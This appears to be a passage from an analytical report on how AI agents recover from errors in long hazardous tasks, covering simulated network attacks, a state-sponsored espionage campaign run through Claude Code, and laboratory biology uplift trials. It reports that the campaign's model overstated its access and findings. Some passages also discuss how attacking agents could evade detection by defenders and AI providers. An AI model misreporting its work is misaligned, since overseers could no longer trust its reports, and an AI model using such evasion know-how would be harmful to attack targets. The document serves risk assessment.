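In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* gave failure to recover from simple errors as one reason why autonomous attacks remained limited. In April, a model completed a long simulated attack for the first time. The test used The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network on which researchers test attack and defence) that AISI built to represent a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

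AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished.

Under the chain formula, a small improvement at each step could explain the increase from an average of 16 steps to 22. Suppose all the steps are equally hard and one unrepaired error ends the attempt. A model that averages 16 steps then has about a 95.3% chance of getting through each step, and one that averages 22 has about a 97.6% chance. The rate of unrepaired errors per step falls by about half, from 4.7% to 2.4%. The formula doesn't distinguish between fewer errors and better recovery, so either could explain the change.

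With these values, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%, but both finished fewer. Each model made ten attempts, so the shortfall could be due to chance, or a few late steps could be much harder than the rest.

Mythos Preview did get stuck at particular points on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It failed in the section on ordinary office computing, so the test provided little evidence of how well it could handle the equipment itself.

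AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 a month later. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is small enough to be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Two long attacks with different goals became possible for AI agents about a month apart, after improvements to a single model. This is roughly what the argument's conclusion predicts. However, both attacks began on similar office computer systems, and both ranges were small and undefended. Real industrial sites have operators and safety systems that the agents did not face.

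### A harder network without a planted route

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no weak route deliberately left for models to find, unlike its earlier ranges. It represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, following many standard defensive practices. The agent's only instruction was to take administrative control of the research systems.

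AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's results don't prove that it always succeeds.

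A change this abrupt makes a warning hard to use. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so success went from zero to 100% within a few months. Sol might have done better with more time, a larger budget or different prompts, in which case the true change was less abrupt.

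Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users. Automated protection was running, but nobody was there to respond to alerts.

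### RAND's comparison of agents with people

In a separate comparison, agents solved security challenges that people had failed even with AI assistance. The research institute RAND had earlier measured uplift, the gain in a person's performance from AI assistance, in capture-the-flag challenges. Competitors in these challenges prove they have broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The participants included novices and people with some technical or security background. Almost none of them solved the harder challenges, though they had eight hours and could use the leading chatbots of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift.

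In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge.

The two results differ for at least two reasons. The 2026 models were newer, and they could act for themselves. A person using a chatbot has to carry out its suggestions, notice when one fails and describe the failure accurately enough for the chatbot to diagnose it. An agent reads the error message directly. Some of the improvement in recovery could therefore come from giving a model access to its own results rather than from greater ability. To separate these causes, RAND would have to test the August 2025 models as agents, or give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

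The agents still needed some help. A person had to step in when a program hung, meaning it stopped responding without reporting an error. A hang is a quiet failure, at least at first, because the program looks like it is still working. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on the same system, so not every success started from the beginning.

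### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Tests leave out much of what attackers face, so real operations are a useful check. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected in September. The company judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that agents automated about 80% to 90% of the operation.

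People still chose the targets, checked the results and made the main decisions. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how the model regularly overstated what it had achieved. It reported access it did not have and presented publicly available information as a significant discovery. People therefore had to check whether its credentials worked and whether its findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign.

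These were quiet failures, and they support the second premise better than the general statement that agents struggled with long attacks. The model was wrong about the state of its own operation and did not detect the error; a person did. But people may have chosen to keep other decisions for themselves. A government that wants particular secrets has reasons to choose the targets itself, however capable its agents are.

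The share of work automated is also a poor measure of how close agents were to working alone. If people handle four of an attack's 30 steps, agents do 87% of the work. But if agents would succeed at each of those four steps half of the time, they would complete all four without a person in only 6% of attacks.

False findings may have become less of a problem since then. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025, AI-generated reports of imaginary flaws were a burden on projects that pay for bug reports. By 2026, curl was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than it had before people began using AI to write reports. This is only indirect evidence about agents. The people submitting reports may have become better at checking them, and the number of confirmed flaws could rise because more people were looking.

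Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* states that models can now combine single tasks into full operations, and cites a group of autonomous agents that sustained an intrusion for several days. But some real intrusions don't require such persistence. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Where security is that weak, an attack may be short enough to succeed without much error recovery.

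### Recovery, knowledge or larger budgets

Agents failed at long simulated attacks in late 2025, and in November 2026 they completed a hardened one every time. They may have become better at recovering from errors, but they also knew more and had larger budgets.

A larger token budget clearly helps. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges in the spring, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Of six single tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. But budget can't explain why Mythos Preview completed more steps than Opus 4.6, because both could use up to 100 million tokens.

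Extra tokens help an agent much more if it learns from each failure and tries something better than if it repeats the same failed action. AISI found that recent models benefit more from higher token limits than older ones do, which suggests that they make better use of further attempts, though they might instead spend the tokens on longer planning before they act.

The evidence for better knowledge, or at least better technical skill, is also strong. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real software and devices with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Sol could complete some long attacks, since it scored 27% on whole scenarios, but it never got through Zero Energy. It may have been unable to find a route that nobody had planted.

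The behaviour on Zero Energy doesn't separate the two explanations. An agent that repairs a broken tool has recovered from an error. If it tests a reasonable hypothesis and finds it false, it hasn't made an error, but it must still read the result and change its approach, as it would after one. It must also know enough to think of a better hypothesis.

None of the published scores measures recovery separately. AISI reports completed runs, steps, time and cost, and RAND reports success, time and cost. Irregular comes closest, because its scenarios require recovery from failed actions and it records failures such as dead-end planning and inadequate troubleshooting. But its results for these models combine everything into one success rate, and Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* acknowledges that its measure of how errors build up over a long attack is still coarse.

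Cyber ranges are simulated networks that researchers can return to a saved state, so they would suit the experiment described earlier, in which an older and a newer model continue tasks with and without a mistake.

Until someone does this, the second premise looks more plausible for weakly defended networks than for hardened ones. The agents of late 2025 already had many of the separate skills needed to attack a weak network, and they mainly lacked the ability to combine those skills and correct their mistakes. On a hardened network, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have had to find a way in, even with better error recovery.

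### How defenders change the value of a retry

When an agent attacks a network, a failed action may trigger an alert, and a security team that investigates may remove the agent's access. The agent then loses its progress, even if it knew how to repair the original error. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that layers of defence are useful partly because they force an attacker to try repeatedly, and each try gives defenders another chance to notice and expel it. They cite modelling in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

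A small extension of the chain formula shows why. Suppose each try at a step works with probability *p*, and the agent recovers from every failed try and tries again. On an unwatched network, it always finishes. Now suppose that each failed try has a probability *a* of getting the agent expelled. Its chance *s* of getting through a step satisfies *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*s*, because after a failure that nobody acts on, it is back where it started. Solving this gives

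*s* = *p* / (*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)).

The table shows the chance of completing a 32-step attack.

| Chance that a failed try leads to expulsion (*a*) | 90% of tries work | 50% of tries work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% | 73% |
| 5% | 84% | 21% |
| 10% | 70% | 5% |
| 20% | 49% | 0.3% |

Both agents recover perfectly from any failure that defenders miss, so they succeed equally often on an unwatched network. On a watched network, the agent that fails more often does far worse. Better recovery can't close this gap, because defenders may notice a failure before the agent can recover from it. To succeed, the agent has to make fewer errors or make them less noticeable.

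Irregular's results suggest that agents have improved much less at avoiding detection. Success at evasion tasks hardly changed across the three OpenAI models, while success at whole scenarios rose steeply. The scenarios do include monitoring tools that respond to an attacker's actions, so GPT-6 Astra can overcome some opposition, but it had no success against fully hardened targets.

AISI's ranges have not yet tested this. In April there was no penalty for setting off an alert, and in July AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders. Zero Energy added automated protection, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts don't show whether it could have kept its access with a security team looking for it. Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

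The formula may overstate defenders' strength because it assumes that the chance of expulsion stays the same. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their behaviour, stay below the activity level that triggers an alert, and spread their work over several AI providers so that none sees the whole attack. Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the group ran its campaign through Anthropic's model. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers avoids that kind of detection.

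Defenders may also be slower to adopt AI. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. And an alert helps only if someone acts on it during the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that started in the evening could be over before a team working office hours saw the first alert.

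## Laboratory biology as a test of the argument

Laboratory biology is a harder test of the argument than network intrusion, because failures take longer to appear and each new attempt costs more. If AI models that are good at finding faults on paper also helped people finish laboratory work, that would be strong evidence that recovery carries over to difficult fields.

Biologists call diagnosis and repair "troubleshooting". By mid-2025, the best models answered written troubleshooting questions better than most specialists. But in a large trial that summer, novices with access to such models were no more likely than other novices to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks.

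### Why failed experiments are hard to repair

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and programming, where software can check a proposed solution almost immediately and at negligible cost. In those fields, an AI system can generate a huge number of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive, and its result answers only part of the question.

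Many laboratory failures also give no immediate sign. A tube with slightly too little of an ingredient looks like any other tube, and the experimenter may learn of the mistake only the next day, when nothing has grown. The cause could be a wrong amount, a wrong ingredient, contamination or a faulty instrument. An empty dish is consistent with any of these, so it narrows the search less than a program's error message usually does.

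Suppose a failed experiment has four equally likely causes and each attempt at a repair takes a week. Someone who tries the causes in random order needs 2.5 attempts on average. Three such problems in a row would take that person an average of 7.5 weeks, compared with three weeks for someone who always identifies the cause correctly. With a program that takes a minute to run, the difference would be 4.5 minutes instead of 4.5 weeks. Persistence can therefore make up for poor diagnosis much more easily in software than in a laboratory.

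Much of the skill in laboratory work is also manual. A person can carry out a model's correct instruction badly, and unless the model has its own camera or instruments, its only information about what happened is the person's report.

### What the written test measures

The best-known evidence of AI skill at troubleshooting comes from the Virology Capabilities Test. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Human experts got 21.1% of the text-only questions right.

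That score looks low partly because a correct answer requires picking out every true statement from a list of 4 to 10. Someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time would get only 21% of six-statement questions right. The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, as they might in their laboratories.

The person who writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed the problem and chosen which observations to mention. The test therefore measures diagnosis, but it provides little evidence about detection and does not cover repair by hand.

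### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group.

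The study had five tasks, including three core tasks that represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The organisers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

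The table combines success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with results from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
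| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all the core tasks. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). But two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

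The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit, but it limits how large the benefit could have been. At the top of the confidence interval, AI would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%, and five out of six novices would still have failed. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

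The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better at 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its summary.) The steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. A group that gets more people through the first step of a task will tend to stay ahead at the later ones.

The clearest benefit was in cell culture. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four. The difference in success rates could be due to chance, because the researchers tested several tasks and did not adjust for the number.

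### How the novices got stuck

Participants could not ask other people for help. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and let them read discussion forums but not post. Members of the AI group could ask the models questions, and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% of them never uploaded an image, although this count excludes images sent to Claude. When a culture looked wrong, the model often had only a beginner's description of it. The novice had to notice the result and know which details to pass on, as did the chatbot users in RAND's security challenges.

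People who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, though this doesn't show that the advice was useless, because those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

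The models' advice was weakest in DNA assembly, where they often recommended the wrong materials. To find out how much this mattered, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined laboratory notebooks and chat records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task. In their last attempt, 33 used the right pieces of DNA, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

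Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 participants as requesting the correct materials, but many of the 56 had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. The count therefore made it look as if almost everyone who failed did so in the lab work. In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 were following a plan that could not work, however carefully they carried it out. Neither they nor the models had corrected the error by the time they stopped, even though participants could send their DNA for sequencing and get the results within a day.

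Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also be more careful at the bench. Bad advice was also not the only obstacle, since 17 people had a workable plan and still failed. These counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether its members planned worse than people who relied on web searches.

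### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task that involved getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who could use both OpenAI's o1 and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time.

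Each day's work depended on the previous day's, so the task was a short chain of the kind the argument is about. Nine of the ten participants got through the first day, but only four of those nine got through the second, and all four then finished.

When participants could not continue, an expert gave them brief guidance and they made a second attempt. This raised the AI group's total to four out of five. The paper gives the other group's total as three out of five, but mentions only one success on a second attempt, which would make the total two. The successes on second attempts don't show how well novices recover with AI alone, because an expert had helped them.

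In early versions of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could take video and sound. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, though its long answers slowed people down. The mistakes in Active Site's trial are more damaging because a novice can see that a button is missing but can't see that a piece of DNA is the wrong one.

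Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that future studies could include mislabelled samples or leave out some materials, creating problems that are hard to diagnose. That would measure troubleshooting more directly than either trial did. If both groups received the same faulty sample, researchers could count how many people in each group noticed the problem, found its cause and corrected it.

### The same models on computer-based tasks

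Novices gained much more from AI when the work was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores available, they also did better than experts who had only the internet.

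These novices used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models from the same period as those in Active Site's trial, so the models' age can't explain why AI helped so much more on a computer than in the lab.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the bench tasks required things the written problems did not, such as steady hands, accurate observation and enough time to repeat a failed experiment. Comparing ratios may also account for some of it, because a fourfold gain is impossible when 55% of people already succeed without AI, as in cell culture. But only 6.6% completed all three core tasks without AI, so a fourfold gain was possible there.

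### What better models or better users might change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The older models also performed much worse with badly written prompts. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, especially in DNA assembly.

The 2025 results suggest that better advice on DNA assembly alone would have had a limited effect. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at virus production, so even if everyone had assembled the DNA correctly, at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks. More could have done so only if the models had also helped with virus production, or if the time saved on assembly had allowed more attempts at producing the virus.

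Novices may also not have used the models as well as they could have. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices who were using models, so the novices must sometimes have ignored good answers or asked the wrong questions. METR suggests that many participants in Active Site's trial may have been slow to learn how to use AI. More practice would help with this, but it would help less with judging the advice, since a beginner often lacks the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer.

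Trained biologists are better placed to do that, so they might gain more from AI than novices do. But they already know much of what the models could tell them. Active Site's trial can't show whether experts gain more, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. METR argues that researchers should start designing trials of experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in original research. If experts do gain more, a trial of novices would give a late warning because it would leave out the first people AI made newly capable.

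Most experts had expected Active Site's trial to find a larger effect. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the respondents' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI.

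### Newer models and AI-directed laboratories

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described bench trials with more advanced models as future work. More recent evidence comes from tests in which agents interpret laboratory records without doing the experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records the laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next step. The researchers scored its choice on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

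GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right one to run next. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This resembles the blind spot in self-correction, where models could correct a mistake but did so only when prompted. In a laboratory, an agent that needs the hint will run the wrong experiment first and lose days.

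The scores probably understate the agents' ability, because a laboratory's own decision is not always the best one and Reilly and colleagues made tasks harder if a model solved them too easily. Many of the decisions may also have been ordinary research choices that involved no error to repair.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test that is closer to troubleshooting, with 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI notes that tests based on published figures may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations that are part of everyday laboratory work. Scientists mostly publish figures from experiments that worked, so a model can become good at reading them without learning what a failure looks like.

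To direct a laboratory, an AI system would have to interpret each result, revise its hypothesis and choose the next experiment. Zitnik reports that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories later confirmed, but describes the evidence for this full cycle as "still often anecdotal". Confirmed findings don't show how often a system noticed that an experiment had gone wrong, or how many failed attempts it needed. Zitnik also envisages scientists still choosing which experiments to pursue while AI keeps track of which hypothesis each result bears on, in which case some of the recovery from errors would still come from people.

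Cameras could give a model a better view of the bench. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system that assists people during experiments. After training with it for a week, junior scientists got results in one procedure that Cong, one of its developers, could not tell apart from experts' results. This is weak evidence because it covers only one procedure, relies on a developer's judgement, and involves junior scientists, who already know more than the novices in Active Site's trial.

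A system that watches the work could point out a handling mistake as it happens, rather than leaving the person to discover it days later. This would expose some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, even if the model were no better at recovering from them. It would not help someone who was carefully carrying out the wrong plan, unless the model could also detect that the plan was wrong.

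## People, restarts and outside checks in place of the agent's own recovery

Even if unrecovered errors are the main reason agents fail at a hazardous workflow, as the second premise states, they may not be the main obstacle to completing it. A person can spot the error, someone can run the task again, or a program can check the results and return the agent to an earlier state. The agent's own recovery matters less the better these substitutes work.

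### Running the task again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *P* and attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *P*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *P*)ᵏ.

An attacker who needs only one success can often succeed with an agent that usually fails, by running it repeatedly. When *P* is 0.3, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 97% of the time. That value of *P* is realistic, since Mythos Preview completed a long simulated attack in 3 of its first 10 attempts.

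Restarts are a poor substitute for recovery on long tasks. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right and never recovers from an error needs 70 attempts for a 95% chance of finishing a 30-step task, and about 1,670 for a 60-step task.

The calculation also holds only if attempts are quick, cheap, independent and harmless when they fail, and if someone can recognise a success. Attempts at network intrusion are often cheap. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so ten would cost about $1,700. Ten attempts in a laboratory could take months.

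A failed attempt makes later success less likely if it alerts a defender or uses up scarce material. Suppose *P*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.3, and each failure has a 20% chance of preventing any further attempts. The chance of succeeding within ten attempts is then 68%, compared with 97% if failures never prevented further attempts. If each failure has a 50% chance of preventing further attempts, the chance falls to 46%.

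### Attempts that fail for the same reason

Of the restart formula's conditions, real agents most clearly violate independence between attempts. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models eight attempts at each of 45 auditing tasks. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28% to 29% of single attempts. At that rate, the formula predicts that a model will pass about 93% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but these three passed only 58%, 58% and 44%.

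The formula fails here because it uses an average success rate, and success rates differ widely between tasks. Across all the models, agents passed 95% of attempts at one type of audit document and 4% at another. If an agent has a 60% chance on half of its tasks and no chance on the rest, it passes 30% of single attempts on average, but it can't solve more than half of the tasks even with ten attempts at each. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that the formula overstates the chance of at least one success when attempts share a hidden condition that affects their chance of success, such as the difficulty of the task.

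Better recovery could let an agent complete a task it always fails by making the same mistake, but not a task it fails because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

However, repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is beyond a model's ability. In *Bank-World* (2026), each of three models failed all eight attempts at 5 to 8 of 25 banking tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that zero observed successes do not imply a success rate of zero. Safety tests often allow about ten attempts, and a model with a 1% success rate would have a 90% chance of failing all of them. An attacker who could make 300 independent attempts with the same model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

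### Recognising a success

Restarting also requires a way to tell which attempt worked. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had the small model Llama 3 8B answer the same maths problems many times. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. But when the final answer was the most common one, or the one that a scoring model rated highest, accuracy improved little after about 100 attempts, because neither method could reliably pick out the right answers.

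One attempt at high reasoning effort can succeed more often than several attempts at lower effort for about the same money. In Huang and colleagues' test, three attempts by GPT-6 Astra at medium effort cost about $8.90 per task, and at least one passed on 65% of tasks. A single attempt at maximum effort cost $8.27 and passed 71% of the time, with no need to choose between answers.

A second model can also review the first one's work. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the same finished audit documents, 29% of which were correct, and asked them to fix any errors. After review, between 33% and 62% were correct, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 62%, but it reached 69% when it did the tasks from scratch. GPT-6 Astra reached 33% as a reviewer and 44% from scratch. With only one review per document, these gaps could be due to chance, but they suggest that a strong model may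 do better by starting again than by repairing another model's work.

### Returning to an earlier state

AgentRewind, from August 2026, lets an agent return to a saved copy of its files and context, so it keeps progress that a restart would lose. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses how far back to go and writes a note about what went wrong, which it receives when it resumes.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they built, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first unmet requirement. The run ended in failure if five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The researchers compared rewinding with carrying on from the current state and with restarting using notes from earlier attempts. They also tested a separate small model that blocked actions it classified as unsafe.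 The table gives the share of tasks completed on MettleBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4, MettleBench | GPT-5.4 mini, MettleBench | GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Carry on, with unsafe actions blocked | 34.1% | 36.2% | – |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

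One task shows why rewinding can work better than continuing or restarting. GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library, but then ran another program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. When it continued, it recreated the files with the wrong contents. When it restarted, it got the files back but lost the repairs, and 26 new attempts did not complete the task. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

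Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one twice, once with an agent that could rewind and once with an agent that could only carry on. The agents that could rewind completed 15 of the tasks, and the others completed 4. This is good evidence that rewinding caused the difference, because both agents started from identical files and context.

The gain may be smaller on other tasks. MettleBench contains many ordinary operations that an agent cannot reverse with its usual tools, which favours a system that can reverse them. On Terminal-Bench, rewinding completed only four more tasks than carrying on, and restarting completed seven fewer.

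AgentRewind also replaces only part of recovery. The checking program did much of the detection, and all the strategies used it. The agent still had to decide when to go back, how far, and what to do differently. Without the note about the failed attempt, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the rate for carrying on.

This fits what Wang and colleagues found in their 95 failed runs. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in something like the plan or the instructions, so the agent would probably have repeated it after its state was restored.

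An outside reviewer can help an agent decide when to return to an earlier state. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a second copy of the agent's model reviewed its progress at intervals and whenever the agent asked. On simulated science tasks, the open model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time without this system, 73.4% with reviews only at the agent's request, and 76.8% with scheduled reviews as well. The scheduled reviews therefore helped a little, although the reviewer was no more capable than the agent.

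Badly chosen interventions can lower an agent's success rate. An older method, which backtracked about three times per task compared with about once for Yu and colleagues' system, reduced DeepSeek-V3's success rate to 53.5%. In the AgentRewind experiment, the small model that blocked actions nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate.

### What software cannot restore

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't take back a network request, a message or a change the agent made through an outside service. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that goes further by recording, for each change to a remote service, an action that would reverse it. If an agent created an account, for example, the reversing action could be to delete it, but people who had already seen the account would still know about it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run and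 retain memory over long periods, the ability to undo outside effects such as payments or deletions is especially rare.

This limit matters more for hazardous workflows than for software engineering. An attacker can restore the computer the agent runs on, but cannot restore the target's network or withdraw alerts a defender has already received. Software also cannot restore a used-up sample or a suspicious victim's trust. These systems are most useful in the stages the attacker fully controls, such as writing and testing code, where agents already recover comparatively well.

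### Help from people

A person can supply what software can't, including knowledge of the subject and of the situation outside the agent's context. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for instance, people checked the agents' findings and made the main decisions.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, measured how agents perform when people give them part of the solution in advance. It tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. In one condition, the agent received only the challenge. In the other, it answered a series of questions that led towards the solution, such as which file contained the weakness.

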